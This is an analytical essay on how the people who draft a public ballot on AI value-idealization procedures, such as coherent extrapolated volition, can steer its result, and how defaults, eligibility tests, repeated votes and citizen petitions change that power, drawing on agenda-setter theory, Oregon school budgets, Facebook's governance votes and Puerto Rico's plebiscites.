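# Open Nomination, Rival Drafts and Citizen-Written Menus for a Public Vote on How AI Should Idealize Human Values

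## What the vote would decide and how a drafter can steer it

A value-idealization procedure is a rule that starts from what people want now and derives what they would want under better conditions, such as more knowledge or longer reflection. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with giving AI systems acceptable goals, have proposed that a very capable AI should follow such a rule instead of acting on people's present wishes. A ratification vote is a public vote on whether to give authority to one such procedure. Nobody has held one, so the available evidence comes from voting theory, ordinary referendums and AI companies' consultations with the public. Applying that evidence to a ratification vote requires justification.

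The menu is the set of procedures on the ballot, and the drafter is whoever chooses them. The drafter could be the company that built the AI, a ministry or an international commission. Even if the count is honest and voters are attentive, the drafter can shape the result by choosing which procedures voters get to compare.

### Present wishes and corrected wishes

The best-known procedure of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He starts with one person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but leave him without the diamond. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

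For humanity as a whole, the AI would act on what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes agree. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a mild, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Where the wishes diverge, the AI should leave the options open.

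Yudkowsky sorts corrections to people's wishes by what he calls distance. At a short distance, people would readily agree with their corrected wish once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, they would need long education and argument before it looked obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. Fred and the boxes are a short-distance case. Fred's wish to kill a man he hates, which he would repudiate if his hatred faded, is a medium-distance one.

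Somebody still has to choose the rule that the AI starts from. As Yudkowsky writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Different reasonable starting rules might lead to the same outcome or to different ones. A programmer who looks through several workable rules for one they like is gerrymandering, and Yudkowsky measures their influence by the number of rules they try. He would tolerate three tries, or about 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of 3), but not sixteen, which is four bits. By the same measure, a drafter who privately examines sixteen procedures and submits a favourite to the public has used four bits of influence before anyone votes.

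### Why no expert can settle the menu

A drafter has to use judgment if no procedure for idealizing values is plainly the right one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that none is, even for a single person. He criticizes the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value, because he finds no satisfactory way to determine which idealized version that is.

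Full information is not enough to determine what a person's idealized self would want, because facts alone do not settle a conflict between two things the person cares about for their own sake, and the order in which someone learns things may change what they end up wanting. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may regard it as brainwashing but will call it an insight after reading it. What the idealized self wants therefore depends on whether it has read the book, and no further fact determines whether it should.

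Using people's present attitudes to pick the procedure instead has two problems. Many people are as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value, and this approach leaves them no way to be wrong about the choice. Asking which procedure the idealized self would pick is circular. It is also too easy a test to pass, since thorough enough brainwashing would also leave its victim endorsing the brainwashing.

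Carlsmith grants that many different idealizations might converge in the end, and that even if they don't, they may agree on much, since hardly any plausible version of a person would devote their life to eating bricks. So his argument shows that procedures can lead to different outcomes, but not how different. If all serious procedures led to nearly the same outcome, a drafter who steered the vote would gain almost nothing. Nobody has shown that they do, and recent work in alignment does not rely on it. *Positive Alignment* (2026), for example, builds its approach without assuming that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) goes further and argues that human values define no unique, static target at all. A whole population adds a difficulty that Carlsmith's single person does not have, because a procedure must specify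 how to combine people's values as well as how to idealize them.

No panel of experts can therefore certify that the procedure on the ballot is the correct one, because choosing what goes on the menu is a choice about values.

Idealization is attractive because people's present decisions are often poor guides to what they want, and Yudkowsky gives this as the reason direct voting is a bad idea for now. The same reasoning casts doubt on letting uncorrected people choose the method of correction. Part of the answer is that somebody has to supply the starting point, and the alternative to the public's uncorrected judgement is the drafter's. Another part is Carlsmith's conclusion that people may choose to treat the output of some process as authoritative, to a greater or lesser degree. A ratification vote would let the public make that choice.

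Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia entry on Yudkowsky's proposal, adds a practical reason for voting on procedures rather than results. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can still agree on which experiment would settle the question, and they agree more easily before they know the result.

### A lone drafter and a yes-or-no vote

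The standard account of a drafter's power is about school budgets. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied American localities where a board or an official proposes a level of spending and residents vote yes or no. Political scientists call this drafter the agenda setter. If the proposal fails, a level of spending fixed by law takes effect. This is the default, the outcome if no option passes, which the research literature also calls the reversion.

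Earlier theory had predicted that majority voting would deliver what the median voter wants, meaning the voter with half the electorate on each side when views lie along one line. That prediction assumed competition, in which a candidate who offers too much spending loses to a rival who offers less. Romer and Rosenthal modeled a vote without such a rival.

The arithmetic is short. Write *m* for the median voter's ideal and *d* for the default, with *d* below *m*, and suppose that voters dislike equal distances equally. The default leaves the median voter *m* − *d* short of her ideal. She will therefore accept any proposal that overshoots her ideal by no more than that, which means anything up to

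*m* + (*m* − *d*) = 2*m* − *d*.

A proposal passes if the median voter, whose ideal is *m*, consents to it. A voter prefers a proposal *x* to the default *d* when the voter's ideal lies above the halfway point between *d* and *x*. At *x* = 2*m* − *d* the halfway point is exactly *m*, so the median voter is indifferent and everyone above her votes yes. If the proposal is any higher, she and everyone below her vote no. A drafter who wants as much as possible therefore proposes 2*m* − *d*, while one whose ideal lies between *m* and that limit proposes that ideal and gets it.

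A worse default gives the drafter more power, because each step down in *d* raises the limit by one step. The formula assumes that voters equally dislike outcomes the same distance above and below their ideal, but Romer and Rosenthal prove the general tendency without that assumption. They suggested testing it on school budgets in Oregon, where the legal fallback varied widely between districts. If the default is at or above the median voter's ideal, no higher proposal can beat it, and the drafter does best to leave it in place.

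The drafter has this power because nobody else may put a proposal in front of the voters. Romer and Rosenthal write that the crucial feature is "barriers to entry" in the formulation of alternatives, a phrase from the economics of monopoly for the obstacles that keep rival firms out of a market. The median voter cannot hold out for something better, because a no vote brings her only the default. The voters in the model know exactly what they are voting on, and the drafter need not have bad motives. Romer and Rosenthal have in mind people like school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that the community needs more of what they provide.

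This makes a large majority weak evidence that a proposal was good. In one of their examples, a highway department asks three voters to approve a new bridge to replace an old one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department wins approval for a bridge so expensive that all three voters would have preferred a cheaper one.

Proposals for safeguarding idealization often include a yes-or-no check. Yudkowsky considers a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and decides only whether to proceed or stop. The Arbital entry lets the project's contributors, through their own extrapolated wishes, approve or reject the result for everyone but not amend it. Such a check can stop an outcome that the checker finds intolerable, but it can't improve an acceptable one.

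### One hundred invented voters

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the drafter's advantage. A scale from 0 to 10 measures how far a procedure may depart from people's present views, much like Yudkowsky's distance. Four options lie on this scale, and each of 100 voters has an ideal position that matches one of them.

| Option | Place on the scale | What the AI would follow | Voters whose ideal is here |
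|---|---|---|---|
| D (default) | 1 | The developer's current value document | 24 |
| L | 3 | Present views with factual errors corrected | 21 |
| M | 4 | The result of long, assisted deliberation by real people | 18 |
| S | 7 | Full extrapolation | 37 |

The default has real counterparts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and character that the company wants its AI model Claude to have. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, points out that the document makes Anthropic's decision-making processes the final authority. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as evolving with experience and public feedback. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, the company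 decided what to do and adopted some changes. In the example, D is at 1 rather than 0 because a developer who writes such a document already selects among what people say they want.

The voters' spread is broadly plausible, because the same disagreement recurs in the literature. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) objects to treating a hypothetical, idealized state as truer to human values than the messy preferences people actually express. A voter who agrees would be near the bottom of the scale, and an admirer of Yudkowsky's proposal would be near 7.

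Suppose the drafter's ideal is 9, and a voter equally far from both options votes for the proposal over the default. The median voter is at 4, since 45 voters have ideals below 4 and 37 have ideals above it. The formula gives 2 × 4 − 1 = 7, which is the position of S, so the drafter puts S alone on the ballot against D. The 24 voters at 1 and the 21 at 3 vote no. The 37 at 7 vote yes, as do the 18 at 4, who are three steps from either option. S passes, 55 to 45.

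Here are the votes the public would have cast on every pair, had anyone asked.

| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| M against D | M wins 76 to 24 |
| M against L | M wins 55 to 45 |
| M against S | M wins 63 to 37 |
| L against D | L wins 76 to 24 |
| L against S | L wins 63 to 37 |
| S against D | S wins 55 to 45 |

M would beat every other option in a two-way vote, which makes it the pairwise winner, or what voting theorists call the Condorcet winner. S would lose heavily to both M and L, but the drafter has arranged the one contest it can win. The drafter's gain is how far the adopted option lies from the pairwise winner in the drafter's direction, which here is 7 − 4 = 3.

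Rejecting S would not have helped the median voter, because it would have left D in force, and D is just as far from that voter as S, on the other side. With nothing else on the ballot, a public whose majority favours M cannot get it.

### How much the drafter's advantage depends on the assumptions

The rule about ties hardly matters. If indifferent voters said no, the drafter could propose 6.9 and win by the same 55 to 45.

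The drafter's gain depends heavily on the assumption that voters dislike equal distances equally. If they mind a procedure that goes too far twice as much as one that stops equally short, the voters at 4 accept nothing above 5.5, and the drafter's gain falls to 1.5. If they mind it half as much, perhaps because they are desperate to take the decision away from a company, the drafter can pass the full 9, for a gain of 5. Caution about overreach seems more likely. Yudkowsky wanted distant extrapolations to have much less force when they recommend an action than when they warn against one. But nobody has measured whether the public is similarly cautious.

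The drafter in the model also knows precisely what voters will accept, while a real one would have to guess. If the middle group might turn out to be at 3.5, the highest safe proposal drops from 7 to 6. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), a theoretical study of a proposer who is unsure what the other side will veto, the proposer may do best to offer a whole menu, and the party with the veto then often gets its first choice. That model has a single party with a veto, while an electorate has many voters who want different things, so it suggests only that uncertainty can weaken a drafter's monopoly. Opinion polls would remove much of that uncertainty.

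Voters may be unable to tell S from M, because procedures for idealizing values are technical and their consequences are hard to foresee. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, model a proposer who privately knows which policies are workable and picks one for someone else to approve. The approver can sometimes judge the proposal, but an approver who can't has to reason from the fact that the proposer chose it.

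In their worked example there are eight workable policies, and the approver can evaluate the proposal one time in four. The proposer offers something good for both sides in about 84 percent of cases, but an approver who cannot evaluate the proposal accepts it only about 17 percent of the time. Overall, just 34 percent of proposals pass, and both sides would do better if the proposal were drawn at random. The mechanism could well carry over to a referendum, although the percentages will not, because informed and uninformed people vote side by side and take cues from parties, experts and friends. Voters who distrust a lone drafter may reject a good procedure and leave the default in place, so even a drafter with no wish to steer has a reason to give up sole control of the menu.

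Requiring that drafter to list more options may not solve the problem. Ali and colleagues find that a broad menu restores trust because the proposer runs out of self-serving options. In their example, when the number of workable policies is large, the menu must include at least 37 percent of them. A narrow menu can do worse than a single proposal, since the proposer can fill it with favourites and add one attractive option for those able to recognise it. Three options from one drafter might therefore protect voters less than they appear to.

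### What a single line leaves out

Besides their distance from present views, procedures differ in whose wishes they count. A comment below the Arbital entry lists some candidates: every living person equally, every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, people in proportion to their present influence, everyone who has ever lived, and future generations. Procedures also differ in whether anyone may inspect the result before the AI acts on it, and in whether anything is off limits. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a floor of fixed constraints, including honesty, that would hold even against people's extrapolated wishes.

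When procedures differ in two such ways, there may be no pairwise winner. Take three procedures, again invented. P corrects factual errors and counts only living people. Q extrapolates fully and counts only living people. R relies on long deliberation and gives weight to future generations. A group of 34 voters cares most about counting only the living and, after that, prefers small departures from present views, so it ranks P above Q above R. A group of 33 wants to move as far as possible from present views and ranks Q above R above P. The remaining 33 care most about future generations and then about small departures, so they rank R above P above Q. P beats Q by 67 to 33, Q beats R by 67 to 33, and R beats P by 66 to 34. Each voter's ranking is coherent, but every option loses to some other, so a drafter who chooses which two go to the vote can choose the winner.

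The default alone can cause the same trouble. In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, voters' views about new bridges fit on a single scale of cost, but the old bridge is a different kind of object and has no place on that scale. For some qualities of old bridge, majority preferences then form a cycle: the old bridge beats the median voter's favourite new one, another new bridge beats the old one, and the favourite beats that other new bridge. A developer's value document is more like the old bridge than like a small dose of extrapolation. It contains commitments on many subjects, and Anthropic's even includes the hope that Claude will be good by the standards of a consensus that might grow out of humanity's moral traditions. Placing such a document at 1 on a scale of departure from present views is therefore a convenient simplification.

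When there is no pairwise winner, there is no baseline for measuring the drafter's gain. A rougher measure is the largest majority that would have preferred some workable option missing from the menu to the winner. For S in the invented example, that majority is 63 of 100. When preferences run in a circle, some such majority exists whichever option wins. The measure then shows how bad the omission was, but not which option should have won.

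### What to measure

The drafter's gain is the main measure for judging any change to the design. It should be close to zero, so a large negative gain is not a success either. If the vote fails and D survives, the gain is 4 − 1 = 3 steps in the other direction, and the public is again three steps from the option a majority prefers to all others.

Romer and Rosenthal grant, however, that controlled agendas always produce a decision and appear to minimise the burden of deciding. Any alternative to a lone drafter will take more money, both from the organisers and from people who want to propose an option. It will also take more time, during which the default continues to govern the AI. Voters will also have to do more work, since comparing four options in pairs takes six comparisons and comparing ten takes 45.

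Opening the menu also raises the risk of admitting a bad option, and a procedure's flaws may be hard to see. In one proposal for combining people's wishes, described on Arbital, representatives of different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, one of them is chosen at random to dictate the outcome. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this could hand the future to a tiny minority who sincerely want everyone else to suffer, because their one-in-a-hundred chance of becoming dictator would frighten the rest into conceding everything. Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement his proposal. Voters reading a ballot summary would be unlikely to catch such a flaw, so someone has to check the options before the vote.

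Whoever does the checking gains some of the power the drafter loses, as do the people who fund petitions, brief a citizens' assembly or shortlist nominations. The last yardstick is therefore the number and size of these new openings for capture, the points where an organised interest could take over the menu more easily than it could win over the public.

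## Fixing the default, the eligibility test and the number of votes

Before anyone drafts a procedure for the ballot, someone has to decide what happens if nothing passes, which proposals can go before voters, and how many times the public will vote. A drafter who makes these decisions keeps much of the power they would have as the only drafter, even if others can later add options to the menu.

### Where the default lies

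In the invented electorate of 100, the median voter is at 4 and the drafter at 9. If the drafter can write a procedure for any point on the scale, the limit 2*m* − *d* gives the results below for defaults up to 4.

| Default | Best outcome the drafter can get | Drafter's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |

If the default is at 6, the drafter leaves it in place. The drafter's gain therefore equals the distance between the default and the median voter's ideal, whichever side the default is on. A failed vote also leaves the public that far from the median voter's ideal. So if the default is one step away, the harm is at most one step, whether the drafter steers the vote or the vote fails.

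A company that writes both the proposal and the default can widen this distance before the vote. If it deletes the passages of its value document that correct people's mistaken requests, the default falls from 1 to 0 and the company can win 8 instead of 7. To prevent this, organisers should freeze the default's text before drafting starts and let a different body approve urgent repairs. The drawback is that the company can't freely improve a document that already governs a working AI.

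Organisers could also raise the default to 3 by requiring the developer to correct factual errors until voters approve something else, which would cut the gain to 1. But nobody knows before the vote where the median voter is, and an organiser who aims for 4 is trying to enact the public's choice without asking the public. It seems safer to keep the current arrangement and remove only the parts that would make a failed vote intolerable, such as a developer's right to rewrite the document at will.

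### Oregon's school budgets

The best evidence on defaults comes from Oregon's school budgets, which Romer and Rosenthal had suggested as a test of their model. *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal 1982) covers 111 districts that held budget elections in 1971. The state constitution fixed the default level of spending, which in many districts was too low to run the schools. In some districts, schools had closed for several months after voters rejected a budget.

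Using a statistical model of the proposals and votes, Ladha and colleagues estimated that schools could not open on less than about $211 per student. Officials in districts with a default just below that amount proposed about 14 percent more than those in districts just above it. The average proposal was $957. The model controls for household income, local tax costs and family size, but other differences between districts could still explain part of the gap.

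Voters also misjudged the default. They behaved as if state aid, which averaged $229 per student, did not exist, although districts would have received it even if voters refused the proposal. If they had fully understood the aid, voters in nearly every district would have known that the schools could stay open. A drafter can therefore gain from a default that only looks bad. In a ratification vote, someone other than the drafter should describe the default, and the ballot should give it as much space as the proposal.

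Oregon later changed the default. Before 1987 it was often zero or very low. From 1987 through 1990 a "safety net" set it at no less than the previous year's spending, not adjusted for inflation. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, used the change to test the theory again and found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This is stronger evidence than the 1971 comparison because the law changed the default within one state, though other things may also have changed in those years.

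School budgets recur every year, lie on a single scale of cost and fund something that parents can see. An idealization procedure has none of these features, so Oregon's percentages don't apply to it. But the incentive still applies, since it depends only on voters fearing the default and having no third option.

### Voting again after a defeat

Oregon's officials could also hold another vote if a budget lost. In 1971, all 111 districts in the sample eventually passed a budget, 69 at the first attempt, 25 at the second, 13 at the third and four at the fourth. Officials made few concessions to get these budgets approved. Of the 42 proposals that lost the first time, they resubmitted 16 unchanged and three slightly higher, and cut only ten by more than 2 percent.

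Ladha and colleagues had expected proposals to fall from one vote to the next, but suggest that the electorate changed instead. Earlier research found higher turnout at the election that passed a budget than at the first one. In a Michigan district, an identical budget passed on the second attempt, when more women with school-age children voted. In some Oregon districts, the number of no votes fell even as turnout rose, perhaps because opponents gave in as closure approached.

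Repeated votes favour the drafter even if nobody changes their mind, because only a yes ends the series. If a proposal has a 40 percent chance at each of four independent votes, it has an 87 percent chance of passing at least once. Random variation in turnout matters much less in a national electorate than in a school district, but campaign money, news and fatigue also vary from one vote to the next. This advantage is a bigger problem when nobody can withdraw the procedure once an AI is following it.

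A second vote doesn't help voters hold out for a better offer if the same drafter also writes the final proposal. In the running example, voters who refuse a procedure at 7 will face 7 again at the final vote, and the median voter will have no better reason to refuse it then. After a defeat, the right to draft should therefore pass to someone else, and the default should stay the same.

### Amending the winner

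The drafter can gain even more if each winning proposal becomes the default for the next vote. A company might first ask the public to approve a modest procedure and then propose a series of amendments. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) analyses such a series, with a single drafter who chooses each proposal after seeing the previous result. In the model, voters anticipate later proposals, and the drafter can't commit to them in advance.

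In their example, the default is Z, and the drafter likes W best, then X, then Y, then Z. The majority preferences they assume can arise with just three voters.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

All three voters prefer the default, Z, to the drafter's favourite, W. If there is only one vote, the drafter proposes Y and gets it, because voters 2 and 3 prefer it to Z. If there are three votes, she proposes Y, then X, then W, and each passes.

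Voters can't keep Z even if they look ahead, because only the drafter can propose and a majority would always leave Z for Y. If they reject Y at the first vote, the drafter still has two votes left, enough to move them from Z to Y and then from Y to X. The first vote is therefore a choice between W, which follows if Y passes, and X, which follows if it fails. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so they vote for Y.

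Ali, Bernheim and colleagues prove that the drafter gets her favourite outcome from any starting default if enough votes are held and if, for every other outcome, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. If the second condition fails, there are some defaults from which she won't get her favourite.

When options lie on a single line, the condition usually fails. In the running example, once the drafter has reached 7, no majority will go further towards 9, so amendments add nothing to her gain. But when voters judge options by distance in three or more dimensions, the condition almost always holds. Procedures for idealizing values differ in at least four dimensions, including whose wishes they count and what is off limits, so a real ratification vote could resemble the three-voter example more than the single-line one.

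The theorem also assumes that the drafter knows everyone's preferences and that nobody else can propose. Real drafters know less and may need many rounds of voting, but payments make their task easier. In an earlier version of the paper, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), three rounds are enough when the drafter can attach transfers of money to a proposal, even if passing it takes two-thirds of the vote. A developer that offered voters a share of its AI revenue along with its procedure would be in a similar position, so organisers should keep payments and unrelated matters off the ballot.

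Removing the limit on the number of votes weakens the drafter. In the same example, she can't get beyond Y, because voters know that she would later turn X into W. She does best with a moderate number of votes and a fixed deadline. But an endless series of votes is impractical for deciding who may govern an AI, and it would leave the AI's developers without a settled rule. Holding a single vote in each round of drafting, and letting other drafters propose later amendments, would remove most of the danger from the drafter with much smaller drawbacks.

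### When too few people vote

Facebook's user votes of 2009 and 2012 are a close precedent for a company submitting its own governing documents to the public. Under rules announced in February 2009 (Facebook 2009), the company published a draft, took comments, revised the draft and put it to a vote. The result was binding only if more than 30 percent of active users took part. *A Democracy called Facebook* (Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos) reports that later drafts also needed 7,000 comments to reach a vote.

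Facebook had said that the first ballot might include other alternatives. But Associated Press' *Facebook users' vote ending way short of threshold* (2009) reported that users could choose only the current terms or the company's revision.

| Vote | People voting | Users at the time | Majority | What Facebook adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | More than 600,000 | 200 million | 74% for the revision | The revision |
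| June 2012 | 342,632 | More than 900 million | 87% for the existing terms | The revision |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | More than 1 billion | 88% for the existing terms | The revision |

Turnout never exceeded 0.4 percent. After the first vote, Facebook's general counsel said the company would consider lowering the threshold (Ortutay, 2009, *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*). Three years later, Schrage wrote in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote* (2012) that the process had not changed. The last revision combined abolishing the votes with new messaging filters and the use of data from Instagram. Schrage reported in *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) that 589,141 people had voted to keep the existing documents and that Facebook would adopt the new ones.

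Low turnout returned the decision to Facebook rather than keeping the existing terms in force, so the default was whatever Facebook wanted. In the running example, this is like setting the default at 9, the drafter's own ideal, for a gain of 5. To bind the company in December 2012, opponents would have needed more than 300 million people to vote, about 450 times the number who did.

The company also controlled the notices about the vote, which Schrage says it sent through emails and news feeds. But Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments from the period of the last vote and found complaints from users who had heard too late, including some who had found the notice in a spam folder. More people might vote on an AI's values than on a website's terms, but a company with users worldwide would have the same difficulty reaching them.

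If low turnout instead leaves the old arrangement in force, opponents can block a change by not voting. Wagenaar, in *Status Quo Bias in Multi-Option Referendum Designs*, notes that turnout and majority requirements can create barriers to new policies. In the running example, M beats D by 76 to 24. If the rules require 80 percent turnout and D's 24 supporters stay at home, turnout is only 76 percent and M fails, even though every vote cast is for it. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes instead avoids this, because opponents then gain nothing by staying away.

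### Ballots without the default, and "none of these"

A drafter can also leave the default off the ballot. In 2017 the government of Puerto Rico, a US territory, planned a vote on the island's political status with two options: statehood, or independence with or without a negotiated association with the United States. People content with the existing status had no option to vote for. The law authorising the vote, published by the Puerto Rico State Elections Commission (2017), cited a 2012 vote in which 54 percent rejected that status.

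The US Department of Justice refused to certify the ballot, and Fox News' *US to Puerto Rico add another option to status referendum* reported that the refusal held up $2.5 million in federal funds. In a letter quoted by Puerto Rico Report, the department argued that the 2012 result might no longer reflect the people's "present will". It also found some of the ballot's descriptions misleading, including a claim that only statehood guaranteed American citizenship by birth.

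Puerto Rico then added the current status as a third option. But according to Puerto Rico Report's *Revised Puerto Rico Plebiscite Ballot*, the wording ruled out an "enhanced commonwealth", an improved version of the current status that some voters wanted. Several parties and groups called for a boycott. The Congressional Research Service's *Political Status of Puerto Rico* (2017) puts turnout at 23.0 percent, with 97.2 percent of votes for statehood, 1.5 percent for independence or free association and 1.3 percent for the current status. Only about 22 percent of the electorate had voted for statehood, and little could be learned from the result about what everyone else wanted.

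Puerto Rico's 1998 ballot let voters reject all the listed options by choosing "none of the above." That choice won a narrow majority after supporters of the existing commonwealth objected to how the ballot described that status. Voters had clearly rejected the menu, but the result did not determine what should happen next.

In a ratification vote, the value of a "none of these" option depends on what happens if it wins. Suppose the ballot offers D, S and "none of these", each voter picks one, and a win for "none" leads to a new ballot from other drafters. If the 39 voters at 3 and 4 expected M to appear next time, they would choose "none", which would win with 39 votes to 37 for S and 24 for D. If a win for "none" left D in force, the option would have the same effect as D and could split D's supporters. If the same drafter wrote the next ballot, S could return. The option is therefore worth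 including only with a fixed date for the next vote and a new drafter. Organisers should also allow it to win only once, because supporters of D could otherwise use it to keep postponing a decision.

### What an eligibility test should check

Once other people can nominate procedures, someone has to screen out those too vague to carry out or too dangerous to risk. Even specialists can miss a flaw like the one Cederborg found, which makes extortion possible. A workable eligibility test would cover five things.

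| Requirement | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Does the text cover whose wishes count, how to correct and combine them, and what to do when they conflict? | Compare it with a published list |
| Clarity | Would different engineers build the same thing from it? | Two teams apply it separately to the same cases |
| Workability | Can anyone carry it out with available AI and data? | A small trial on questions whose answers people can inspect |
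| Safety | Could someone exploit it, or could it cause harm that nobody can reverse? | Paid reviewers search for failures |
| Fair description | Does the ballot summary match the full text? | Rival nominators review it |

Completeness matters because the developer will have to fill any gap after the vote. If voters approve "long, assisted deliberation" and the text leaves out who selects the participants, the developer will have to decide that, which makes it a drafter again.

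The workability check isn't neutral between procedures. Reviewers can test L by correcting a factual error and asking the person concerned whether they accept the result. They can't test S that way, because full extrapolation may lead to conclusions that people today can't judge. Requiring equally strong evidence for both would therefore push the menu towards present views. Reviewers could ask for evidence about the parts of S that they can test and publish a warning about the rest, but how much uncertainty to tolerate is partly a question of values. Reviewers have no special authority to decide whether a procedure's values are the right ones, and they should not rule on it.

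### Who does the checking

The developer knows its AI best and has the most to gain from excluding rivals. A government agency is more independent of the company but may favour its own government's views. Judges have experience deciding whether a text is clear, but they would need technical help with the rest of the eligibility test. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would have a government technical body review proposed AI constitutions without choosing among them. Separating review from choice is useful, but it doesn't remove the reviewer's influence.

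Two rejections are enough to undo an open menu in the running example. Suppose D, L, M and S have all been nominated, and the count picks the pairwise winner. With all four on the ballot, M wins. If the checker rejects M as unclear, the winner is L, which is one step below the median voter. If the checker also rejects L, only S and D remain, and S wins by 55 to 45. The drafter's gain is then back to 3, although the drafter only proposed S.

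Several independent panels would make it harder for one biased checker to do this, but choosing a rule for combining their verdicts involves a trade-off. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose each of three panels wrongly rejects a sound procedure 10 percent of the time and misses a dangerous flaw 20 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Sound procedures rejected | Dangerous procedures admitted |
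|---|---|---|
| One panel decides | 10% | 20% |
| Any of three panels can reject | 27% | 0.8% |
| Two of three panels must reject | 2.8% | 10.4% |

Panels with the same training and employers would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. The better rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the test is too strict, it may exclude the option that most voters want, and only nominators who can afford engineers and lawyers will get through. If the test is too loose, voters may hand authority to a procedure that nobody can stop. A wrongly excluded procedure can usually return at a later vote, which is a reason to let any one panel reject a procedure for irreversible harm but require two panels to reject it on other grounds. But if the default is causing serious harm, waiting for a later vote prolongs that harm.

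Publishing the criteria before nominations open stops a checker from inventing a rule to exclude a particular option. Puerto Rico's experience suggests that this won't prevent every dispute. Congress had specified in advance what the Justice Department was to certify, but the statehood advocates at PR51st argued that the department had rejected the ballot on other grounds and had started to draft the ballot it was supposed to check.

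Written reasons at least let nominators respond. After the department explained its objections, Puerto Rico revised the ballot and still held the vote on the planned day, less than two months later. Organisers of a ratification vote could allow a similar period for repairs, so that nominators can add a missing clause instead of having their draft excluded. They should also assess the default and the drafter's own proposal in the same way as the rivals, and publish the results. Otherwise a checker could apply the published criteria honestly to every rival and still favour the drafter by searching the rivals harder for flaws.

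An appeal should go to people who took no part in the first decision, and they should rule before the ballot is printed. Judges could decide whether the checker had applied the criteria, while a new technical panel repeated any disputed test. Organisers also need a rule for appeals that aren't decided in time. They could print the procedure with a warning if the dispute is about clarity or workability, and hold it over to the next vote if the dispute is about irreversible harm. A checker who wanted to keep a rival off the ballot would then have to allege irreversible harm, and the evidence for that charge should be examined most closely.

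## Letting petitions add options to the ballot

In the running example, S wins because only the drafter can put a procedure on the ballot. Open nomination lets others do so too, usually once they have collected a fixed number of signatures (the signature threshold). Voters in 26 American states, Switzerland, Uruguay and several other countries can petition to propose a law or challenge one.

### From a first text to a place on the ballot

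A nomination would start with a small committee of voters who take responsibility for a text. Organisers could require every committee to publish its funders and the names of the people who wrote its text. This would be easier than barring companies, parties and foreign governments from nominating, since any of them could pay a committee to do it for them.

The committee should be able to read the drafter's proposal before writing its own, so that it can change what voters dislike. A few Swiss cantons have used a right like this, called the constructive referendum. People who object to a law the cantonal parliament has passed can petition for a complete alternative (a counter-draft), and voters then decide on both.

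The drafter may want to answer a petition by revising the proposal. In Switzerland, the sponsors of an initiative (a measure that citizens propose by petition) may withdraw it if parliament offers an alternative they can accept. This simplifies the ballot, but the sponsors and parliament may settle on something that suits them better than it suits voters. Hug (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Initiatives*, suggests on theoretical grounds that voters have less influence when the government can respond to a petition than when it must guess in advance what would provoke one. In a ratification vote, the drafter could be free to revise the proposal, but an option that has reached the threshold should stay on the ballot even if its committee wants to withdraw it.

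The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommends letting citizens submit a counter-draft in general terms, so that people without legal skills can take part. *Amending and Extending Referendum Ballots* (Wagenaar, 2023) reports this advice, but also reports the political scientist David Altman's objection that changing a text after people have signed it betrays them. A vague text would also fail the eligibility test. The committee can avoid both problems by filing a plain outline first, turning it into a full text with expert help, and only then collecting most of its signatures.

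| Step | What happens | Suggested time |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The committee submits an outline with 1,000 signatures | 1 month |
| Drafting | Experts help to complete the text, and the committee answers public comments | 3 months |
| Eligibility test | Checkers examine the text and hear appeals | 2 months |
| Collection | The committee gathers signatures for the final text | 6 months |
| Verification | Officials check the signatures, and the committee replaces invalid ones | 1 month |

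This adds up to 13 months. Collection is the obvious step to shorten, but a short period favours committees that can pay collectors over those that rely on volunteers. California allows 180 days to collect signatures for an initiative. Backers of a Swiss solar energy initiative needed 100,000 signatures and collected 114,824 between 1993 and 1995.

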